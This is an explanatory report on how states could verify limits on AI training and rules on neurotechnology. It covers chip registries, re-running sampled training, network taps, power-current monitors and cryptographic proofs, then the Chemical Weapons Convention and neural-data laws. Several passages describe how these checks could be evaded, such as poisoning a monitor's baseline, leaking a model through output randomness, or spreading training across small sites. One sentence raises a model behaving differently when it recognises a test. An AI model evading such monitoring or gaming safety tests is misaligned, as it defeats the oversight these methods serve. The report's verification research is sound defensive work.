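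Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The method's main weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering before rival states relied on them. The method also gives no information about a chip that never connects to a network. Inspectors would at least have a reason to visit if a registered chip didn't respond, but nobody would notice an unregistered one.

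Some companies already track their own hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar tracking system across its data centres to guard against theft. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. A tool controlled by the chips' owner is useful against theft, but an owner who wants to break an agreement can presumably decline to use it.

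### The American chip-tracking bill

The United States is close to making some form of location check compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips into China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. The package was not yet law, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) expected Congress to pass it within days.

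The committee's version of the bill wouldn't necessarily require chips to be tracked. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, and the department could choose a location signal from the chip, an audit, or a legal declaration by the company. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports the criticism.

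The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work for about ten full-time employees and cost a total of $12 million by 2031. These employees would write regulations, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters. Ten people can't also inspect data centres around the world, so the companies would probably do most of the checking.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia didn't confirm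 his account. The demonstrations on H100s make Foster's account more plausible, although a demonstration is much easier than a system that works on millions of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects that a built-in location check gives hackers a new way to attack the chip. That risk would matter even more under a treaty, because a state would have to accept such a mechanism in its own most sensitive machines.

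The bill would help an international agreement by paying for the technology and testing it at scale. It would not be a model for one, because it covers only chips sent abroad and provides for reporting to only one government. China has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). An agreed registry would have to let Chinese officials confirm the location of chips in Virginia and American officials confirm the location of chips in Inner Mongolia, and neither government has offered anything like that.

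### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Even a good registry has to be updated as AI research advances. Ansari notes that the compute used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months, which makes those systems easier to detect. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which makes systems with that capability harder to detect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

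Suppose that rate continues and that 10²⁷ operations is the right limit today. Training a system at that level in 90 days now takes about 320,000 H100s. After five halvings, or 40 months, it would take 10,000, about as many as in the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. At the slower end of the range, reaching that point would take about six years, and at the faster end about two. The site needed for this training could therefore become small enough for satellites to miss within the life of a fairly short treaty. States could lower the limit to match, but that would not make the smaller sites easier to find. The draft agreement's ban on some research is partly an attempt to slow the fall in the number of chips needed.

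Developers normally train a model on chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but newer methods of distributed training need less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion word fragments. By the usual rule, that took about 6 × 10²² operations, which is 6% of the draft agreement's upper limit and six times the level at which monitoring would begin.

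Spreading a secret project across more sites also requires more staff and purchases, and creates more chances of discovery. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten. Distributed training therefore weakens any rule that exempts small sites, but violators would still risk being caught.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure built-in mechanisms, and that these would need another 4 years to spread widely enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the 40 months in the example above, and chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime. Governments that want to control AI through its hardware would therefore have to start with written records and physical counts. They could begin with the companies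 that own the 15.7 million traced chips, most of which have little reason to hide their chips yet.

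## Checking what known AI chips are used for

Even after matching every chip in a data centre to the registry, inspectors can't tell by examining a chip whether it was used for two months to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. They have no equivalent of the swabs that reveal enriched uranium, so they have to rely on the owner's records, side effects such as network traffic and electric current, and the people who work there.

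### From declaration to verdict

An agreement might forbid training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer declares that it will use 4,000 H100 chips to train a network with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion word fragments, and will then use all 4,000 to answer users' requests. By the usual rule of thumb, the training requires 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within the limit and would take the chips about two months. If the developer secretly kept 1,000 of them training the same model, the total would pass the limit after about 46 more days.

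Baker and colleagues split the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the declared work happen as the developer described it? Does that work satisfy the rule? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the developer have other chips that it never declared? A developer who wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false description of the training 95% of the time, but secret extra training only 30% of the time, the developer will choose the extra training, so the real chance of catching a cheater is 30%.

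The developer starts by giving the inspectors hashes of its code and training data. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. The developer also saves a snapshot of the model's parameters every hour and gives the inspectors hashes of those. The inspectors learn almost nothing about the model from the hashes, but the developer can't secretly change its records later.

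The inspectors then compare the records with other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of this evidence, and they think a full version of any one layer could be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the parties must trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data each chip handles | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Work on chips whose protection someone has broken |
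| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The makers of the taps, which both sides examine | Work that resembles the declared traffic |
| Power and other sensors, plus re-running | Physical signs of work, and whether declared work gives the same result twice | The makers of the sensors and of the computers that re-run the work | Small amounts of work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Staff, to come forward honestly | Projects that only a few loyal people know about |
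| Interviews | What staff say under questioning | The interviewers, not to abuse their access | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | What agents, intercepts and hacking reveal | The agency that reports it | Whatever stays secret |

These layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in two months, which is four times the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement. A run could therefore break that limit and still be too small for some of the layers to detect. The layers are better suited to limits of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

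### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check that the training happened as declared by repeating parts of it. Once the run is over, they pick some hours at random. They load the model snapshot from the start of each hour into a cluster that both sides have secured, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. If the developer used different data or trained for extra steps, the two won't match. The cluster reports only whether they match, so the model stays secret.

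If the developer has falsified a fraction p of the hours, and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false hour is about

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of the hours are falsified, inspectors who check 60 hours have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified hour. The run lasts about 1,460 hours, so this takes roughly 4% of the original compute, and a secured cluster of 400 chips would need 25 days. Inspectors could save time by checking single minutes instead of hours, because the chance depends on the number of pieces they check, not their length. The same cluster could check sixty minutes of training in ten hours. But the developer would have to store a snapshot every minute, and each snapshot of a network this size takes up more than a terabyte.

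As with random inspections of sites, small violations take many more checks to detect than large ones. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

A repeated calculation may also differ slightly from an honest original, because chips round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To avoid accusing honest developers, inspectors would have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for deception. According to Baker and colleagues, spotting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

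In the example, the run was declared accurately, so it would pass every check. Re-running the declared work shows that it took place, but not that the 1,000 chips stopped training when they were supposed to.

### Recording the network traffic

Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues' network taps would record this traffic so that a secured computer could check it against the work the chips' owner declared. If inspectors could interpret the recordings well enough, they could tell, for example, that 1,000 chips were still exchanging updates to a model that had supposedly finished training. Nobody has yet shown how to use such recordings to confirm that a cluster ran only what its owner declared, and the strongest versions of this approach would need new hardware next to the chips.

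Cankaya and colleagues propose watching the data centre's connection to the outside world instead. A single device there would raise an obvious problem of trust. If American inspectors supplied it, a Chinese operator would worry that it was copying models. If the operator supplied it, the inspectors would worry that it was letting hidden data through. The proposed device avoids this by letting each side check the other's parts:

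1. Network messages contain fields, such as sequence numbers, in which an operator could hide information. The device overwrites them with random values. Each side commits to its own random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that someone could hide in their timing.
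3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, through an optical fibre with a passive splitter. The splitter gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator has to supply the original data to a secured cluster, which re-runs the work behind it.

The developer in the example could still train in secret, but it would struggle to get the improved model out of the building. It could use the model inside, though, and send out short results.

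Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, so its detection rate is unknown. Their Python simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point to existing software roughly a thousand times faster than the simulation, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

A more serious weakness is that AI output varies slightly at random. An operator could choose among answers that all pass a near-match check, and so hide about 0.1 bits of data in every word fragment sent to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 3,000 chips that really were answering users in the example could leak a 200-gigabyte model in about a month.

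Software that gives exactly repeatable results would nearly close this leak. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software for one of its leading models in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Even then, the device works only if the building has no other way of sending data. Guards would have to rule out hidden radios, signals sent along the power lines, and people carrying out disks.

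### Measuring the electric current

Electricity use gives inspectors a signal that the operator's software can't simply switch off. They could estimate how much work a site did from the power it drew, then subtract the work the operator declared. If answering users makes up only three-quarters of the estimated work at a site with 4,000 chips, the work of about 1,000 chips is unaccounted for. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well inspectors know how much power each kind of work should use, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem.

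They could also look at the pattern of the current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted activity was reading users' prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of this activity, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar without needing examples of forbidden training. The tests included five ways of disguising training, such as alternating between training and replies, running both at once, and varying the timing of the training steps.

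The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, whichever disguise was used. When Kimpson ran it continuously for a day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among replies, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At the observed rate, 4,000 chips would produce about 450 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and wrote replies for less than half an hour, so the data can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

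The recordings of permitted work are the easiest part to attack, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chip. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of recordings to set the alarm threshold. When 90 seconds of training were included in these recordings, the monitor missed every window of a hidden run in which training and replies shared the chip. The monitor showed no sign of a fault and still flagged undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. Inspectors would need to prevent any training while they record, and then test the monitor with well-hidden training of their own.

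Two other 2026 studies, which Kimpson describes, trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from electric current with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves. But detection fell when the training took a form the classifiers had not seen, in which the chip updates only a small add-on to the model and mixes in other work. It dropped to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% with an additional test. Kimpson's monitor was not tested on this form of training, so its near-perfect record doesn't show that it is better.

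Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about 600 times fewer than the one in the example, and ran on a single chip. A commercial data centre may serve dozens of models, and inspectors would have to record every kind of permitted work. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

### Trusting the chip, or a proof

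The most direct way to find out what a chip did would be for it to keep a record. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could log each program the chip runs and sign the log with a private key. The log could show whether the 1,000 chips were still running training code. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing each other the data. A developer could supply its log and an inspector could supply the test, and both would see only the result.

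But a log can't be trusted if someone has compromised the chip. China would have to trust chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues expect the current ones to be hackable. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique could rule out sabotage by a capable state during a chip's design or manufacture. Software updates can't repair such sabotage, so states might have to replace the chips.

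Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the chip. The AI developer Anthropic and outside collaborators built FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, somewhat like a hash. It can then attach a proof to each reply, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

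*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating it, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes much less computation, and takes about 17 seconds for a request of 1,024 word fragments. To prove a random 1% of the replies from 4,000 chips, a developer would need about 2,900 more chips. Re-running the same 1% would take only about 40 more, but both sides would have to trust the cluster that did it.

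FlashProve covers replies but not training. Even a proof for every reply would not show that the chips did nothing else, so FlashProve would not detect the secret training in the example.

### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors could interview engineers separately about what the 1,000 chips did in a particular week and follow up any contradictions. A whistleblower programme could let staff report confidentially. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main ways to verify what AI developers do, and notes that companies' own reports don't replace outside checks.

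Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 64% if 50 people know, but 10% if five do. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because a government that threatens one engineer's family has probably frightened the other engineers too.

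Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, and they warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to reveal how they learned something, which would make it hard to convince a third country.

In the example, the first sign of trouble might be an unfamiliar current on some of the chips. That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in steps, asking for an explanation before they demand closer checks or a temporary halt. If the developer says the chips were compressing video, inspectors could ask for the program and run it to see whether it produces the same current. If it doesn't, and two engineers give different accounts of that week, the inspectors have a reasonably strong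 case without having seen the model.

### Whether a model is safe

The checks described so far cover how much computing took place and what kind. An agreement might also require each model to pass a safety test before its release. Checking compliance would then also mean verifying both that the test result is authentic and that the model is safe.

It looks possible to verify that safety test results are authentic, even though a developer might test a harmless model and release a different one, see the questions in advance, or alter the result. With Confidential Computing or a secured cluster, inspectors could test a model without seeing it or showing the developer their questions, and would receive only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a small pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. After a test, inspectors could compare the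 hash of the tested model with that of the model in use. This comparison matters because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, and that training would use far too few chips for the methods above to detect it reliably.

Even if a model's test results are genuine, they can give false reassurance. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 tests chosen at random from the kinds of request it will receive. Its failure rate is then below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If it answers ten million requests a day, it could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

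Network and power monitoring cannot show whether a model is safe. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that AI rules call for, notes that the six layers mainly concern the infrastructure around a model, and argues for separate evidence about the mechanisms inside it. Baker and colleagues accept that someone else has to work out which tests and limits reduce the danger. An agreement could therefore require a developer to run agreed tests on a model. Inspectors might be able to verify that the developer ran them, but they have no comparable way to verify that the model is safe.

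### What could start now

In November 2026, a group of American, Chinese and other scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper on how the two countries could verify AI commitments (Shih, Song et al., 2026). It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, oversight probably includes inspections, interviews and audits, proof includes re-running and cryptographic proofs, and infrastructure includes taps, sensors and chip features. Several methods combine proof and infrastructure.

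Shih and colleagues consider some mechanisms more mature than others and want more research and testing before the two countries choose among them. Oversight is the most usable now, because interviews and inspections mainly require permission and trained staff. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, including checks on whether buyers use exported chips for prohibited purposes. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Re-running has reached the pilot stage and FlashProve is a working prototype, but neither is ready to support a treaty alone. The infrastructure is the least developed. Kimpson tested the current monitor on only one chip, and Cankaya and colleagues' network device exists only as a design.

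If states wanted to stop dangerous training soon, they might have to shut down whole data centres and send inspectors to make sure they stayed off. The blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) makes this point and adds that better tools for checking what chips are used for would let the data centres turn back on. The writer does not claim to be an expert, but the need for shutdowns follows from how immature the tools are.

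States could let data centres run models for users but ban all training. Inspectors would then only need to confirm that the chips were running approved models, without measuring how much training each model had received. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that this is probably easier but warns against putting most of the effort into it. Tools for verifying training would let some training continue within agreed limits. This matters politically because the developer in the example could accept a limit of 10²⁵ operations and still build its model, but could not train any model under a total ban.

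### What a pilot between two rivals would need

Engineers are already testing some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has an interest in promoting this work and supplied the hardware for Kimpson's experiment.

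Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a first demonstration of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and that the parts would be comparatively cheap. The demonstration would need the device, one server to answer users and another to re-run the work.

Designing a test that both governments trust would be harder. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with limits on underground nuclear tests. In 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, so that they could compare their methods before relying on them. A joint test of AI chips could start with a narrow claim, such as "these chips only run this model to answer users". Using a model whose parameters are already public would remove most of the risk of theft.

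Both sides would have to examine the equipment without giving the owner a chance to swap it afterwards. Each could bring several identical devices and let the other choose which to install and which to take apart. They would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a detection and how many false alarms are acceptable.

Then each side should try to cheat. An American team would hide training on chips that Chinese inspectors were monitoring, and the teams would later swap roles. Before each trial, the hiding team would give the inspectors a hash of its plan, so that it couldn't change its story after they gave their verdict. Some trials should involve no cheating, because inspectors who accused everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

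The US and Chinese governments at least have a channel for discussing this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to continue talks on AI safety. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using these talks to prepare verification measures. On the Chinese side, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong), published by Tsinghua University, calls for tamper-evident records and for tests that outsiders can repeat. A successful pilot with a public model would not show whether either government would allow the same equipment near a secret one. The next trial could use a commercial model that its developer wants to protect but could tolerate losing.

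## Checking compliance with rules on neurotechnology

An inspector at a data centre knows to start with the chips, but an inspector at a mine suspected of reading its drivers' brain data might find only a box of headbands and a contract with their supplier.

The drivers are probably the best source of evidence, because they know what they wear on their heads. In a mine with 200 drivers, at least one is likely to report a violation. But they don't know what happens to the recordings. A headband with four sensors, each taking 256 two-byte readings a second, produces about 59 megabytes in an eight-hour shift. All 200 drivers would produce about 3 terabytes in a working year, which fits on a portable hard drive. Someone could use an ordinary computer to search the recordings for signs of depression. Perhaps only a handful of people would know about the search, so a report would be much less likely.

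So it is much easier to check whether an employer collects brain data than to check what anyone later infers from it.

### How the task differs from checking AI

| | Training advanced AI | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Advanced chips from a few factories | Almost none for headsets; surgeons and specialised electrodes for implants |
| Visible facilities | Large data centres | Hospitals, laboratories and offices that look like any others |
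| Number of makers | Few at the frontier | Many companies, universities and hospitals |
| Telling permitted use from forbidden use | Hard, but the work leaves traces in power use and network traffic | Often impossible from the device, since the same implant may treat or enhance |
| Where the harm lies | Mostly in the model and what people do with it | In the device, the data or the use, depending on the rule |

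Headset makers can use ordinary electronics, so they don't depend on one company the way makers of AI chips depend on TSMC. A register of every neurotechnology device would also have to cover popular consumer products. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025) mentions that Meta now sells glasses that the wearer controls with a neural wristband. Brain scanners would be easier to register because they are expensive and hard to move, but an inspector who finds one in a hospital can't tell whether doctors use it on patients or police use it on suspects.

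It is also unclear which products an inspector should count. *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* (Heilprin, 2026) cites a forecast that the market for neurotechnology devices could exceed $24 billion by 2027, while UNIDIR quotes estimates for wearable and implanted interfaces that total only $348 million in 2034. The forecasts probably count different things, and two governments could do the same when reporting to each other on their industries. *Neurotechnologies* (Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi, 2023) reports that most development takes place in a few countries, mainly Western ones and China. This helps inspectors, because a small number of national regulators could reach most of the makers.

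Regulators do not always need to distinguish medical from other uses. The EU applies its medical device rules to equipment that sends electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the seller claims no medical purpose, so an inspector only has to establish what the device does. This works less well for headsets that only record brain activity, because they do much the same thing whether the wearer wants to sleep better or an employer wants to find tired drivers.

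### Which rules someone could check

| Rule | Main evidence | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval before testing an implant on people | Hospital records, ethics approvals, surgeons and patients | Yes, in civilian hospitals |
| Sell only approved devices | Devices on the market | Yes |
| Delete a customer's brain data on request | Company policies, servers and staff | Partly |
| Do not infer mental illness from stored recordings | Program code and analysts' accounts | Hardly |
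| Do not develop implants to enhance soldiers | Whatever an army lets others see | Hardly |

Implants are the easiest neurotechnology to check because each one needs a surgeon, an operating theatre and years of follow-up, and a patient whose implant fails has a strong reason to complain. UNIDIR notes that when the company behind the Second Sight visual implant went bankrupt, it left users at risk of infection, and some lost vision. A regulator could require companies to set money aside for long-term care, and could check their accounts before any surgery.

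Company data practices are harder to check because a company can publish one policy and follow another. An inspector could open accounts with artificial brain recordings, each containing a unique pattern, and check whether any were later offered for sale. This might expose a leak, but it couldn't prove that a company had deleted every copy. Andrew adds that differences between countries' privacy laws complicate transfers of neural data. A company might therefore keep its recordings in the country whose laws give inspectors the least access.

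### What the Chemical Weapons Convention can check

No treaty deals specifically with brain devices. The closest binding treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which covers some chemicals that act on the brain and has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students who simulate OPCW meetings, outlines the inspectorate's main tools: declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use.

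States declare any chemical weapons they have, as well as industrial plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. One listed chemical is BZ, which causes delirium and which the United States once stockpiled as a weapon. States must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than 1 kg of it in a year. Inspectors then visit declared sites and check them against the declarations. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, covering over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared.

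The chemical weapons inspection system has worked well for declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, and no declared stockpile remains. But routine inspections start from what a state chooses to declare, which is the same weakness that nuclear accounting had in Iraq.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another can ask the treaty's Executive Council to clarify the matter and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, call for a special session of all the members. It can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets but can't refuse the inspection. The council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

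No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. It might also expect a retaliatory request to inspect its own laboratories. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018, when they launched airstrikes instead. The OPCW did investigate suspected violations in Syria, but under a separate fact-finding mandate.

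In any case, the procedure would work poorly for brain data. After inspectors reach the country, the accused state can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours. Traces of a chemical may survive a hurried clean-up, but a mine could copy its 3 terabytes of recordings and wipe the original drives in much less time than that.

### The Moscow theatre siege and the 2021 decision

The convention defines a toxic chemical by its effects, which include "temporary incapacitation" as well as death and permanent harm. It bans toxic chemicals unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. One permitted purpose is law enforcement, including riot control.

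In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped in an aerosol that made people unconscious, then stormed the building. At least 129 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Russia's health minister said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, and British scientists later found traces of two related drugs in samples from survivors. An inspector who had found the drugs before the siege would have had trouble calling them a violation, because Russia could have said they were for the police.

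Closing this gap took 19 years. In December 2021 the treaty's members adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that law enforcement is not a permitted purpose for using such aerosols. The decision, sponsored by 52 states, explains that fentanyl-type drugs can be safe when a doctor controls the dose, but an aerosol spreads unevenly, so an amount that puts one person to sleep may kill another (OPCW, 2021). According to ANI's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021), the US State Department said that countries could no longer hide work on an offensive capability "under the guise" of law enforcement.

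The decision passed by 85 votes to 10. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* lists Russia, China and Iran among the opponents and warns that opponents may not feel constrained by the decision. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not name the chemicals and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields.

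Support was broad but less overwhelming than the share of yes votes suggests. Quinn (2021), in *OPCW*, explains that a decision needs two-thirds of the states that vote yes or no, and this one got 89%. But OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 states as taking part, so 57 of them abstained or missed the vote. Some abstained because they wanted the treaty's members to decide by consensus. South Korea's delegate said the decision created no obligations and only identified a common understanding. On that reading, it clarifies an existing ban, which is still useful because states can no longer claim that the question is unsettled.

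The decision covers only aerosols used in law enforcement, and it added no new duty to declare or inspect anything. States have to declare riot control agents such as tear gas, but not other chemicals held for policing, and fentanyl is not on the treaty's lists. The rule is therefore clearer, but compliance is no easier to check. The members asked the OPCW's scientific advisers to keep the subject under review. Their next main chance to go further was the review conference of May 2023, which ended without an agreed final document.

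### Why brain devices fall outside the convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that causes harm through its "chemical action on life processes". A device that disorients people with magnetic pulses or focused ultrasound doesn't act chemically, so the convention's ban doesn't cover it, however much harm it does. The ban might cover an implant that released a drug into the brain if someone built it to injure or incapacitate.

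Mantellassi and Madziwa suggest that the chemical and biological weapons treaties are broad enough to cover capabilities that have no peaceful justification. This reading seems too broad for devices that use only electricity, magnetism or sound. Both treaties include a test of purpose, but it applies only to chemicals, biological agents and toxins, and to the equipment for delivering them, so it does not cover a brain stimulator that delivers none of these.

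States could write a similar treaty for brain devices, but inspectors would find it harder to infer purpose from quantity than they do with chemicals. A hospital needs only a few grams of an opioid, so police would have to explain a tonne of it in their warehouse. But a single brain recording may be enough to expose a person's illness, while a company may have good medical reasons to keep a million.

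### Enforcement through national law

For now, national courts and regulators do most of the enforcement. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator who had promoted his country's 2021 constitutional amendment on brain activity, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company stored his brain recordings and that he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. Emotiv replied that it had his consent and anonymised the data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, holding that research on his data required specific consent even if the data was anonymous. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to review the device.

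The case needed no inspector because Emotiv's terms were public and a customer objected to them. Most customers would not have noticed the terms, let alone sued over them. It is also much harder to verify that a company has deleted data than to order it to do so. Chile has since passed a general data protection law that is due to take effect in December 2026 and create an agency with the power to investigate and fine companies. The law could protect ordinary users more than the constitutional amendment does, because the amendment depends on someone bringing a case.

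In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell brain devices directly to consumers. It found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data and set no meaningful limits on that access. Only 14 explicitly let users delete their data. The foundation campaigns for new rights, but the policies are public, so anyone can check its findings. The audit covered only written policies, and some companies may do less than their policies allow while others may violate them.

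In the United States, four states have added neural data to their privacy laws, each with a different definition:

| State | In force | Nervous system covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Whole | Only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Whole | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Whole | Excludes physical effects such as breathing rate |
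| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Excludes signals from nerves in the arms or legs |

These differences determine what an investigator may ask for. A wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would be covered in California but probably not in Connecticut. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy laws also generally don't protect people as employees, so a mine there could collect workers' fatigue scores without breaking those laws. California's law does protect employees, but its rules on neural data would not apply if a mine estimated fatigue from camera images. In September 2025, three senators introduced a federal bill that would first have the Federal Trade Commission study the subject.

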